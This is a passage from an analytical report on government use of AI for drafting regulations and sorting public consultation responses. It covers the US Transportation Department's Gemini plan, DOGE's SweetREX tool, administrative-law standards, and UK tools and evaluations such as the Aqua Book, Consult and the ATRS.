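The officials' main argument is speed. A complex rule can take years to write, and a safety rule cannot prevent accidents while it is being drafted. The presenter also called most of the text in a preamble, the section that explains the rule, "word salad" that Gemini could write. He was partly right, because the department's preambles include standard statements on paperwork, federalism and tribal consultation that change little from one rule to the next. The department also has fewer people to write rules.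 Its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

The same staff losses leave fewer people to check what Gemini writes. Staff told ProPublica that rulemaking takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and one expected the job to shrink to proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. His comparison understates the abilities of current models, which have far more legal knowledge than an intern. However, their fluent drafts give a tired reviewer little reason to look for mistakes, which a supervisor would expect from an intern.

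Much of this account comes from unnamed employees' memories of a presentation, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time.

The department has since disclosed a related use in its AI use plans, an AI agent that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. In April 2026 it also published a long rule on its rulemaking procedures, the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which does not mention AI. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the department has changed its mind about using AI, because it had proposed most of the text in May 2025, months before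 the demonstration. But the procedures apply to everyone who works on its rules, whatever tools they use, and they are hard to reconcile with a 30-day target.

### How a federal rule is made

Under the April procedures, a rule normally goes through these steps:

1. The part of the department that wants the rule submits a request explaining the problem, the legal authority and the likely economic effect. A task force of senior officials decides whether work can start.
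2. Staff draft the rule and a preamble that gives the evidence, the costs and benefits and, for significant rules, the alternatives. A quality officer checks the draft for clarity and technical soundness, and lawyers check that it is legally sufficient.
3. Five offices under the transportation secretary normally review the draft. They should respond within 7 days, and the drafting team should resolve their comments within another 14. The secretary then approves the draft.
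4. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules.
5. The department publishes the proposal and the information behind it. The public generally has at least 30 days to comment, and typically 60 on a significant rule.
6. Officials consider the comments, answer each significant issue in a new preamble, and adopt, change or drop the rule.

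People harmed by a final rule can then challenge it in court.

Step 3 takes 21 of Zerzan's 30 days if everyone involved uses the full time allowed. The two bodies that approve requests in step 1 each meet about once a month, though senior officials can waive that step. Producing a draft in 20 minutes would still save weeks or months of writing. But to meet the 30-day target, reviewers would also have to work faster, and the drafts' nominal authors may know them less well than if they had written them themselves.

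The procedures also require the "best available evidence" for rules based on science or economics. "Good enough" is a risky standard for that evidence, though Zerzan may only have meant that staff should stop polishing their prose.

### What reasoned decision-making demands

The leading case on reasoned decision-making, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was about the Department of Transportation itself. In 1977 the department had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that owners could easily detach, which made the safety benefit doubtful. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the department had not considered simply requiring airbags.

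Under the State Farm test, a court will reject a rule if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis match these failures to known weaknesses of language models. For example, a model may invent a fact that contradicts the evidence, or play down an important consideration because the prompt was slanted. Both work at Governing for Impact, a group that analyses regulatory law.

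The airbag case suggests that omissions are harder for a proofreader to catch than errors. Suppose an official in 1981 had asked a model to justify dropping the requirement on the grounds that people would detach the belts. The model could have produced several accurate pages about belts without mentioning airbags, and someone checking each sentence would have found nothing wrong. A current model would probably raise the airbag option if asked for alternatives, but someone has to ask and then take the answer seriously.

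State Farm also established that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to adopt one. That matters because the most ambitious AI plans in Washington were for deleting regulations.

### SweetREX and 12 minutes of review

In July 2025 *The Washington Post* obtained a plan by DOGE, whose staff also ran the humanities grants review. An AI tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations, and DOGE aimed to eliminate half of them by January 2026, as Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. In the plan, DOGE promised to save 93% of the working hours involved.

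DOGE associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) built a tool for this purpose, SweetREX, and meant to offer it to other agencies. It looks for sections of regulations that no statute requires and speeds up changes to them, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. HUD's reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a spreadsheet with a row for each section. Staff may type only in the yellow cells, where they explain any change as they would to a colleague, and a language model then writes the change into the draft rule.

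Another set of instructions makes elimination "the default case" and asks staff who disagree to note their reasons, according to a FedScoop article quoted by Lambert in *DOGE Pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation Extermination’ Tool to HUD*. Agreeing with a deletion therefore takes less writing than objecting to it, which is the same incentive as in the labelling experiment on forced corrections. One advantage of the spreadsheet over an ordinary draft is that it could record each objection, section by section.

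Asking whether a statute requires a section is also too narrow a test. Many useful rules exist because Congress gave an agency a choice and the agency decided a rule was worth having. The agency can change its mind, but under *State Farm* it has to address the reasons for the old rule, and the fact that no statute requires the rule doesn't address them.

Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE's plan gave a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 3,000 words in that time. The department's April rule on its own procedures is more than 20,000 words long, so a reviewer would get through less than a sixth of it, with no time to open a source or think about alternatives.

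The plan also allowed 0.01 seconds of review per public comment. But according to FedScoop, DOGE's slides pitching SweetREX to HUD estimated that 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours with SweetREX, compared with about 36 hours for human reviewers at present. The table applies each rate to a rule that attracts 500,000 comments.

| Basis | Time per comment | Time for 500,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
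| DOGE plan | 0.01 seconds | 83 minutes |
| SweetREX, as pitched to HUD | 0.09 seconds | 12 hours |
| Human review, as estimated in DOGE's slides | 1.3 seconds | 180 hours |
| One minute each | 60 seconds | 8,333 hours |

The last figure is about four years of full-time work for one person. The slides' estimate for human review works out to 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too short for people to read every comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect". If the estimate is too low, SweetREX would save more time than DOGE claimed, but the error also suggests that its designers didn't understand the work they were automating.

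At a minute per comment, an official could read 83 of the 500,000 comments in 83 minutes, or about one in 6,000. If 500 of the comments raised the same serious safety objection, a random sample of 83 would include at least one of them only about 8% of the time, so the official would almost always depend on the model to find the objection.

A minute for each comment is too strict a standard, though, because large dockets contain many copies of form letters. If 95% of the comments were copies, the remaining 25,000 would take about 417 hours to read at that rate. Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. AI may also be increasing the number of comments. Skerry writes in *Don't Believe the Hype* that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000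 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan.

There is a good case for letting software group comments, but a much weaker one for relying on the sentiment it detects. The agency has to answer significant arguments, not count votes, so a single engineer's letter about a faulty brake test can matter more than 100,000 messages of support. If a tool reports 70% opposition, officials learn very little from that about what they need to answer. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. The same would presumably apply to skewed summaries written by a model.

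### The analogy with computer models

Agencies have used computer models for decades to predict pollution, crashes and costs. Courts allow this but require the agency to explain the model's assumptions and method, and to defend them fully if they are challenged. One court said the safeguard is that final responsibility stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

Ascher and Lewis apply the same rule to language models. An agency that relies on one should explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Ascher had already turned this idea into a list of requests, which Governing for Impact sent to the federal personnel office as a comment on a proposed rule. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, lists eleven items, which cover:

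- whether the agency used AI, and for what
- which product it used, and how it chose, bought and adapted it
- what data the product was trained on
- the prompts and the outputs
- how staff used and checked the outputs
- how the agency protected data, and whether outsiders used AI on the rule

Ascher concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI. But he argues that once someone asks for disclosure in a formal comment, the agency probably has to give a reasoned answer.

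How well the analogy works depends on what the language model did. Suppose the department proposes a new braking standard for lorries. If Gemini read 300 crash studies and reported that the standard would prevent 200 deaths a year, its output is evidence for the rule, much like the output of a crash simulation. Critics would need to know which studies it read, what prompt it was given and how anyone checked the figure. If an engineer worked out the figure and Gemini only turned her notes into paragraphs, its role would be closer to that of a junior lawyer who drafts a paragraph, which agencies don't disclose. Critics would then need the engineer's calculation, and the prompt would add little.

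Comment summaries belong in the same category as the crash studies. An official who answers the objections in a summary relies on it to be complete, and the public can't tell whether it is unless someone compares the finished preamble with the full set of comments.

The analogy also fails because an agency can explain a crash simulation more fully than it can explain Gemini's output. An engineer can list the simulation's equations, and a critic can change the assumed stopping distance and run it again. Nobody can list Gemini's assumptions that way. Google trained the model, the department probably doesn't know on what data, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because, as Jones and Ünel note, its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

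A court that insisted on a full account of a language model's reasoning would in effect ban its use for anything important. Requiring evidence that the model does the particular task well would make more sense. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher suggests that an agency could run the tool on comments from past rules and compare its summaries with those its staff wrote at the time, or check whether it picks up a sample of comments that staff consider important. He also recommends running a prompt more than once, since differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

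The department's April procedures already require some disclosure. A notice of proposed rulemaking must identify all material "data, studies, models" and other information that officials considered or used. The drafters almost certainly meant economic and engineering models, but a Gemini summary of crash studies could count as other information. The department must also publish the material information it relied on, unless it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Many internal memos and drafts are exempt, and government lawyers could argue that prompts are too. In the humanities case, the plaintiffs obtained the prompts only through discovery.

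### How much of the work people must do

Ascher and Lewis go beyond disclosure and argue that the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require "substantive human involvement". The Act requires agencies to consider what the public submits before adopting rules, and courts expect them to examine the evidence and weigh the relevant factors. In their view, an agency that spends 12 minutes approving a course of action chosen by a model has not done this, even if the resulting document reads well.

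They also make a more speculative argument about prejudgment. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", and a model prompted to defend a conclusion may be unable to change its position. But they know of no case where anyone has met that standard, and an agency could answer the objection by prompting the model to argue the other side.

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, expect courts to care less about the process. If a finished rule weighs the evidence, considers alternatives and answers the main comments, they think a judge is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, unless there is outside reason to suspect that it relied on AI too heavily. A rule that does none of this will fail whether a person or an AI wrote it. Disclosing AI use could still lead a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons to rule against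 it.

The disagreement is about whether the law governs only the reasons an agency publishes or also the thinking behind them. Jones and Ünel are probably right about ordinary cases. American courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision, and the judge in the teen pregnancy case found fault with the notices without knowing how anyone had written them. But courts sometimes examine whether an agency's stated reason was its real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. If emails showed that officials chose a rule first, had Gemini write the justification and never considered it themselves, Ascher and Lewis would have a strong case.

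Their argument from unreliability will weaken as models make fewer mistakes, but the argument from deliberation won't, because even if a model never invented a fact, it would still be unclear whether the officials with legal authority had made the choice.

Jones and Ünel suggest keeping that choice with officials by having the model set out three possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Officials then choose one and explain why, which puts the agency in a stronger position than if they adopt a single standard the model proposes. This would have helped in the airbag case if the airbag option had been among the three. It helps less if the model leaves out the best option, so someone who knows the field still needs to ask what is missing.

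They also see more legal risk in public tools such as ChatGPT than in systems trained on an agency's own data. That distinction is less useful for a product like the department's version of Gemini, because the department can choose which documents to give it but the underlying model comes from Google.

Cary Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, makes a different objection, summarised on the Yale blog Notice & Comment. He argues that an agency has to forecast a rule's effects, while a language model only produces plausible sentences about them. This is a good objection to a preamble written from keywords, like the one in the December demonstration. It is weaker if the model writes and runs the code for a proper cost-benefit calculation, as current models can. The agency then has a forecast that others can check and that is subject to the ordinary rules for computer models.

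Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. She worries mainly about removing people from the drafting, because "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Writing a preamble forces an official to notice that two claims conflict or that an objection has no answer. A human in the loop who joins only after drafting misses that experience and is also exposed to automation bias. Dooling's point applies most to the paragraphs that explain why the agency chose one option over another, and least to the standard statements.

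A former general counsel of DOGE has defended the use of AI in rulemaking, arguing that agencies will still need human lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" afterwards. Ascher and Lewis quote the remark and accept that such involvement would change their analysis. The former counsel's position is reasonable and close to theirs, but it is difficult to reconcile with DOGE's 12 minutes unless that time was meant only for a first look.

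The consumer group Public Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking. Skerry, who wrote the group's memo, argues that checking an AI draft would probably take longer than having experts write the rule, because they would have to verify every item and also look for what the model had missed. She adds that models can't make the moral judgements that rules involve, such as how much clean air is worth. She also doubts agencies need help finding subjects for new rules, since the main obstacle is political and corporate opposition to finishing them.

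The point about checking is strong for open-ended tasks. Ascher gives the example of a lawyer who can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a model's claim that it fits all of them. He concludes that an agency shouldn't use a model for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work, and that it should produce only as much AI text as its staff have time to review. These limits would rule out much of the Gemini plan without banning AI.

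A complete ban goes too far because it would stop an agency from asking a model to find contradictions in a human draft or to test whether a cited study supports a claim. Both checks are useful even if the model sometimes gets them wrong. Moral judgements are a reason for officials to choose the options themselves, but they don't require officials to draft every paragraph. Skerry's memo also includes fallback safeguards, such as human verification and a clear label on documents produced even partly by AI.

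### Federal policy and proposals for disclosure

The main federal policy on agencies' own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It urges agencies to adopt AI quickly but sets extra conditions for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and give those affected a way to appeal.

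Whether drafting a rule counts as a high-impact use depends on how "principal basis" applies. A rule on aircraft maintenance is binding and affects safety. If Gemini recommends the inspection interval and officials adopt it, the use looks high-impact. If officials choose the interval and Gemini writes the explanation, the department can argue that the output was not the basis for any decision. Most uses will fall between these two cases, and a department that wants to move fast has a motive to describe them as drafting.

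The conditions, like the older rules for automated decisions, fit rulemaking poorly because rulemaking produces no individual decision for anyone to appeal. Public comment is the closest equivalent to an appeal, but it works only if the agency discloses enough information for people to comment on and then reads their comments.

Congress already requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. These can reveal that the department has a tool for sorting comments, but not whether staff used it on a particular rule. Three bills would change the rules on AI in regulation or official publications:

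| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| REAL Act (H.R. 6571) | Require disclosure when federal officials' publications use content that generative AI created or altered |
| Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act (H.R. 7226) | Have the White House budget office run a yearly AI review for outdated and redundant rules, with each agency deciding whether to act |
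| Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act (H.R. 67) | Bring AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and let them use it to assess mass comments |

Steptoe (2026) lists the first as introduced, and the second reached the House on 22 January 2026, according to AIP's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026). Only the REAL Act is mainly about disclosure. Readers of a 200-page preamble would learn more from a statement that a model had sorted the comments and staff had checked a given number of them than from a label stating only that AI was involved.

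The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that agencies consider transparency when they use AI. It has also suggested using AI to find outdated rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references, tasks where a person can quickly check each result. In June 2026 it adopted new advice on writing preambles in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026). The advice is that agencies should explain their legal authority, the alternatives they considered and any change of policy, and should not claim more certainty than the evidence allows. It doesn't mention drafting by AI.

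It does cite an earlier recommendation that agencies consider discussing in the preamble their use of contractors for rulemaking, which is a useful precedent for AI. A contractor that summarises comments or analyses costs can shape a rule without having any authority over it, and readers may want to know what it did. The same reasoning would apply to a language model given those tasks, whether or not a court accepts the analogy with computer models.

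## Quality assurance of analysis in the British government

The British government has a system for checking analysis before ministers rely on it, whereas American courts examine an agency's reasons only after it has acted and somebody has sued. The main guide is the Aqua Book, named after "analytical quality assurance". It was designed for analysis in general, so it fits policy work better than rules for decisions about individuals do.

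### The Aqua Book and its four roles

In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin, the existing operator, sued, and in October the department cancelled the competition because officials had miscalculated how large a loan each bidder's parent company had to provide as security, partly by treating figures that excluded inflation as if they included it. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the models used across government, and HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015) followed. Beeley's *The Aqua Book* reproduces the first edition's account, which traces the work to "difficulties" with the franchise competition.

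The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It applies to all kinds of analysis used in decisions, including social research, so it covers evidence reviews and consultation summaries as well as spreadsheets. It defines four roles:

- The **commissioner** asks for the analysis, sets the requirements and accepts the result as fit for purpose.
- The **analyst** designs the work, carries it out and tests it.
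- The **assurer** reviews the analyst's tests, adds others where needed and reports errors.
- The **approver** scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

For quick or simple work, one person can fill several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. An official who uses a language model to write the evidence review for the speed-limit briefing is still the analyst. A second model may well find mistakes in the review, but it can't be the assurer, because an individual has to be accountable for each role. In South Africa, an assurer would have had to check the draft AI policy's references if the plan for the work had included that check.

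The amount of checking depends on the risk, which combines how likely an error is with how much harm it would do. New methods need more checking, as does analysis that a decision relies on heavily. Analysts usually can't change how much harm an error would do, so they have to make errors less likely. They should not accept a high risk if they can avoid it, and need the commissioner's agreement to accept a medium one. If there is too little time for proper checks, they should say so in an assurance statement, a short note on what was checked and what the limitations are. For example, if a minister wants the speed-limit advice within a week, analysts may have to state that nobody has opened the studies.

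The book also requires records. Analysts should log each assumption and decision, with the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. They should also log the data and control versions so that others can see who changed what. All analysis must have some documentation, even if the analyst is its only user. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that analysts can use good logs to resist unrealistic demands. These records make up most of an audit trail. The book doesn't specifically require analysts to keep AI prompts and outputs, although prompts are arguably inputs, which analysts should log.

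The book classes AI models as "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot see or easily understand. The same risk assessment applies, but more depends on the design of the work and on experts who check the output. The approver must sign off that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical questions. For generative AI, the book suggests testing the output against known correct answers. Much of the other advice, such as how to divide data between training and testing, concerns predictive models and is of little use to someone drafting an options paper with a chatbot.

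The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, guides civil servants' everyday use of chatbots. One of its ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages. The minister's instruction in June 2026 to read drafts for accuracy and verify every source is more specific but, unlike the Aqua Book, doesn't require a second person to check the work.

A department that buys analysis from outside is still accountable for meeting the book's requirements, so a British client of Deloitte could not have relied on the firm's assurance alone. The book also describes how the energy department trains analysts on a deliberately sabotaged model, which is similar to testing reviewers with planted errors.

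### How Consult sorts responses into themes

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then read every response and record which themes it mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to do much of this with a language model.

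In its public record of the tool, DSIT describes the steps:

1. The model expands each consultation question with background, so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It extracts themes from batches of responses.
4. It merges duplicate themes and rewords them neutrally. "Freedom of choice" could then cover people on both sides of a ban.
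5. It goes back through every response, assigns any themes that apply and gives a reason for each choice.

Officials review the themes between steps 4 and 5 and can merge, split, add or rename them. They can then check the themes assigned to individual responses and correct them by ticking boxes.

The last step provides the provenance. If a consultation report states that 300 people raised road safety, an official can open those 300 responses and read them. This is better than an ordinary chatbot summary, which does not show which responses support each sentence. The model's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because they may not be its real ones. Officials write the final report themselves, so they still have to keep track of which responses support each sentence.

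### The Scottish consultation and the agreement score

Consult's first test on a live consultation concerned the regulation of cosmetic procedures such as fillers. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded between December 2024 and February 2025. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that four Scottish officials reviewed the themes, and six reviewers then divided up the responses and checked the themes Consult had assigned to each one.

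The evaluation measures agreement with an F1 score. For each response,

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + extras + misses)

where matches are themes that both Consult and the reviewer chose, extras are themes that only Consult chose, and misses are themes that only the reviewer chose. The score runs from 0 to 1. Here are three invented responses to a consultation on speed limits:

| Consult's themes | Reviewer's themes | Calculation | F1 |
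|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, journey times | Safety, journey times, enforcement | 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) | 0.80 |
| Safety, pollution | Safety | 2 / (2 + 1 + 0) | 0.67 |
| Cost | Cost | 2 / (2 + 0 + 0) | 1.00 |

The average is 0.82, although the two agreed completely on only one response in three. Swapping the columns would give the same scores, so F1 measures agreement but can't show who was right.

In Scotland the average score was 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged. The median check took 23 seconds. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it included wrong ones.

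Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more to policy than exact counts. That is mostly fair, but the corrections changed the top theme in their own example, the second question. Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B came first with 329 and A had 250, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

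The errors were also concentrated in a few themes. On that second question, reviewers removed theme A from 84 of the 318 responses assigned to it, about a quarter. Errors like these don't cancel out as random ones might, but they are easy to find. An official who checked 30 of those responses would expect about eight mistakes and, at 23 seconds per response, would finish in less than 12 minutes.

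Missing themes are a more serious problem. Consult used the label "Other", which marks a relevant point outside the list of themes, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they thought the person had given a reason. Officials who can check only some of the responses should include plenty that Consult labelled "No Reason Given".

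The officials found reviewing the themes exhausting. They went through several rounds of documents and worried that the list had to be perfect because they couldn't edit it afterwards. They later thought most of the points they had marked "Other" were in Consult's original long list, and that they should have trusted it more. Makinson and colleagues suggest trying the themes on a sample of responses before officials approve them. This would probably help more than extra trust, because officials would see what the themes left out while they could still change them.

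### Why Consult seemed to agree with people better than they agreed with each other

People also disagree with each other about themes, so a fair test needs to compare Consult's disagreements with people to people's disagreements with each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest attempt, which used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Two people independently checked each of the first 17,000 responses, and one person checked each of the rest.

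| Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with a single reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favours Consult because every reviewer started from its answers. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's answers for a quarter of the responses, independently of each other. Consult matches each reviewer 75% of the time. The reviewers match each other only when both keep Consult's answer (56% of the time) or both make the same change (at most another 6%). Consult would therefore score higher even if every change corrected an error. Officials also revised the themes between the two phases, which may have made the later responses easier to classify.

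A similar doubt applies to responses from an online campaign, which the Incubator scored separately. With two reviewers per response, Consult's agreement with them was only about 0.42 to 0.46, slightly below their agreement with each other. Consult's agreement with reviewers rose to about 0.86 when there was one reviewer per response. The increase might be due to better themes or less careful checking, and the published results don't show which.

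Other findings were more clearly encouraging. Consult did about equally well for people with and without a disability, and reviewers found that only 4.5% of responses raised a point outside the list of themes. The median check took 19 seconds, which was usually enough time to read a response because many were only a few dozen words long.

A better test has people choose themes without seeing the tool's answer. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool scored 0.75 against people who had not seen its answers and 0.93 against people who had corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so people deferring to the tool may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 0.93 score shouldn't be read as the accuracy of the tool working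 alone.

The department also reports raw agreement of over 92%, which is less impressive than it sounds. If a theme appears in 5 responses out of 100 and a tool never assigns it, the tool still agrees with a reviewer 95% of the time. The department therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless tool in this example scores zero, because both figures are 95%. The department's tool scored between "substantial" and "almost perfect" on common scales. Where the department could measure how well people agreed with each other, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well.

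DSIT's record describes an earlier and smaller test of Consult, in which two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers, but took 3 minutes rather than 6 hours. The two advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping responses, in about 2.5% of cases. The test used GPT-4o, an outdated model, so a current one would probably do better. But the two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so no model could match them both much more often than that.

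### Whether officials must read every response

In May 2025 the UK government announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing each response, although they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. The Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry in England and Wales, had already used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. Greenberg reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At 19 seconds a check, 22 hours is enough for about 4,200 checks, so the experts can have seen only a sample. The commission's *Interim summary of responses* disclosed both the use of the tool and the comparison with human reviewers.

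The government publicised the finding that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. The fairer figure is in the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, which reports that reviewers left 64% to 69% of responses unchanged.

English law requires a public body that consults to consider the responses conscientiously. In its record, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how AI fits with the need for all responses to be "appropriately read and considered". It is hard to claim that officials have considered an argument if they missed it and the summary omitted it. However, teams working by hand sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas Consult processes all of them. A sensible compromise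 would be for officials to read all the long or expert submissions and sample the others by theme.

The Department for Transport goes further and suggests making the check on individual responses optional, so that officials can focus on getting the themes right and interpreting the results. In its blind tests, the tool found only about 75% of the themes that people had found, which supports checking the themes first. The errors in Scotland suggest that officials should still check a sample of the responses under each theme.

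The software underlying Consult saves time on sorting, but when DSIT used it on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read all of them to write the report. The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### One evidence review with AI and one without

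The Behavioural Insights Team's comparison tested a different kind of analysis. Two government departments commissioned it, and the work took place between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience each reviewed how the spread of new technology affects British growth and productivity. They worked separately from the same briefing and selection criteria. One used ChatGPT, Claude and two tools for finding research papers, Elicit and Consensus. The Behavioural Insights Team recorded the hours for each stage:

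| Stage | Human only | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing them up together | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** |

The 27 hours for revision is slightly below the figure PublicTechnology reported. The AI-assisted researcher had spent 36% less time before revision and 23% less after it, so a department that measured only the time to a first draft would have overestimated the time saved.

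The team judged the final reviews similar in quality. Each set out six ways technology affects growth, four of which were alike, and two of the three conclusions were also similar. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the other review. However, eight of the AI-assisted review's 22 studies dated from before 2010, compared with one of the other's 20. The tools also made mistakes. Claude stated that one study didn't cover the UK, because the paper mentioned its UK coverage only in a footnote.

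The comparison had only one researcher on each side, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the difference between two people. Two people working without AI might also have chosen different studies, so the low overlap in references doesn't show that AI searches badly. The people judging quality also knew which review had used AI, and several admitted being more suspicious of it. The team suggests repeating the exercise on many topics, or giving both researchers the same papers so that only the analysis differs.

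### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The Aqua Book deals mainly with checks inside government, while the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers disclosure to the public. Under the ATRS, public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool, stating who owns it, what it does, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. The government made this mandatory for departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to agencies and other public bodies that serve the public directly. Local councils and police forces don't have to publish records. Police forces had submitted only two when DSIT answered an information request (DSIT, *Response*).

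The duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. The policy gives examples:

| Tool or use | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Software that scores people's eligibility for benefits | Yes |
| A chatbot that answers the public on a government website | Yes |
| A tool that summarises consultation responses for officials | Yes |
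| A chatbot for internal IT support | No |
| Copilot, when individual officials use it to summarise meetings | No |
| A model that forecasts overall demand for a service | No |

Consult is therefore in scope once officials pilot it, because it analyses submissions from the public. Most analysis is out of scope, because the policy is aimed at operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, and models covered by the Aqua Book typically fall outside it. An official who drafts the speed-limit advice with a general chatbot would probably not have to publish anything. The Aqua Book's checks would still apply to the analysis, but the public would have no way of knowing that a model had helped to write it unless someone made a freedom-of-information request, which is how a British minister's ChatGPT prompts became public in 2025.

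Even a published record describes the tool in general, not how officials used it on a particular consultation. It can also be out of date. DSIT's May 2025 record described Consult as not yet deployed, nearly two months after the evaluation of its use in Scotland.

Critics have focused on how few records exist. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the duty was announced. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. The government replied that it was introducing the duty in stages. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the rollout began in March 2024, and each organisation had to list the tools that might be in scope. The government also checks compliance when departments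 seek approval for some digital spending. But under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that says it won't comply has to explain why but isn't automatically refused approval.

The staged rollout explains a slow start, but even if the number of records grew, outsiders couldn't tell whether departments were complying, because they don't know how many tools should have one. Publishing the number of in-scope tools on each organisation's list, with exemptions counted separately, would let Parliament work out the share of records that is missing.

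## Sourcing rules for American intelligence analysis

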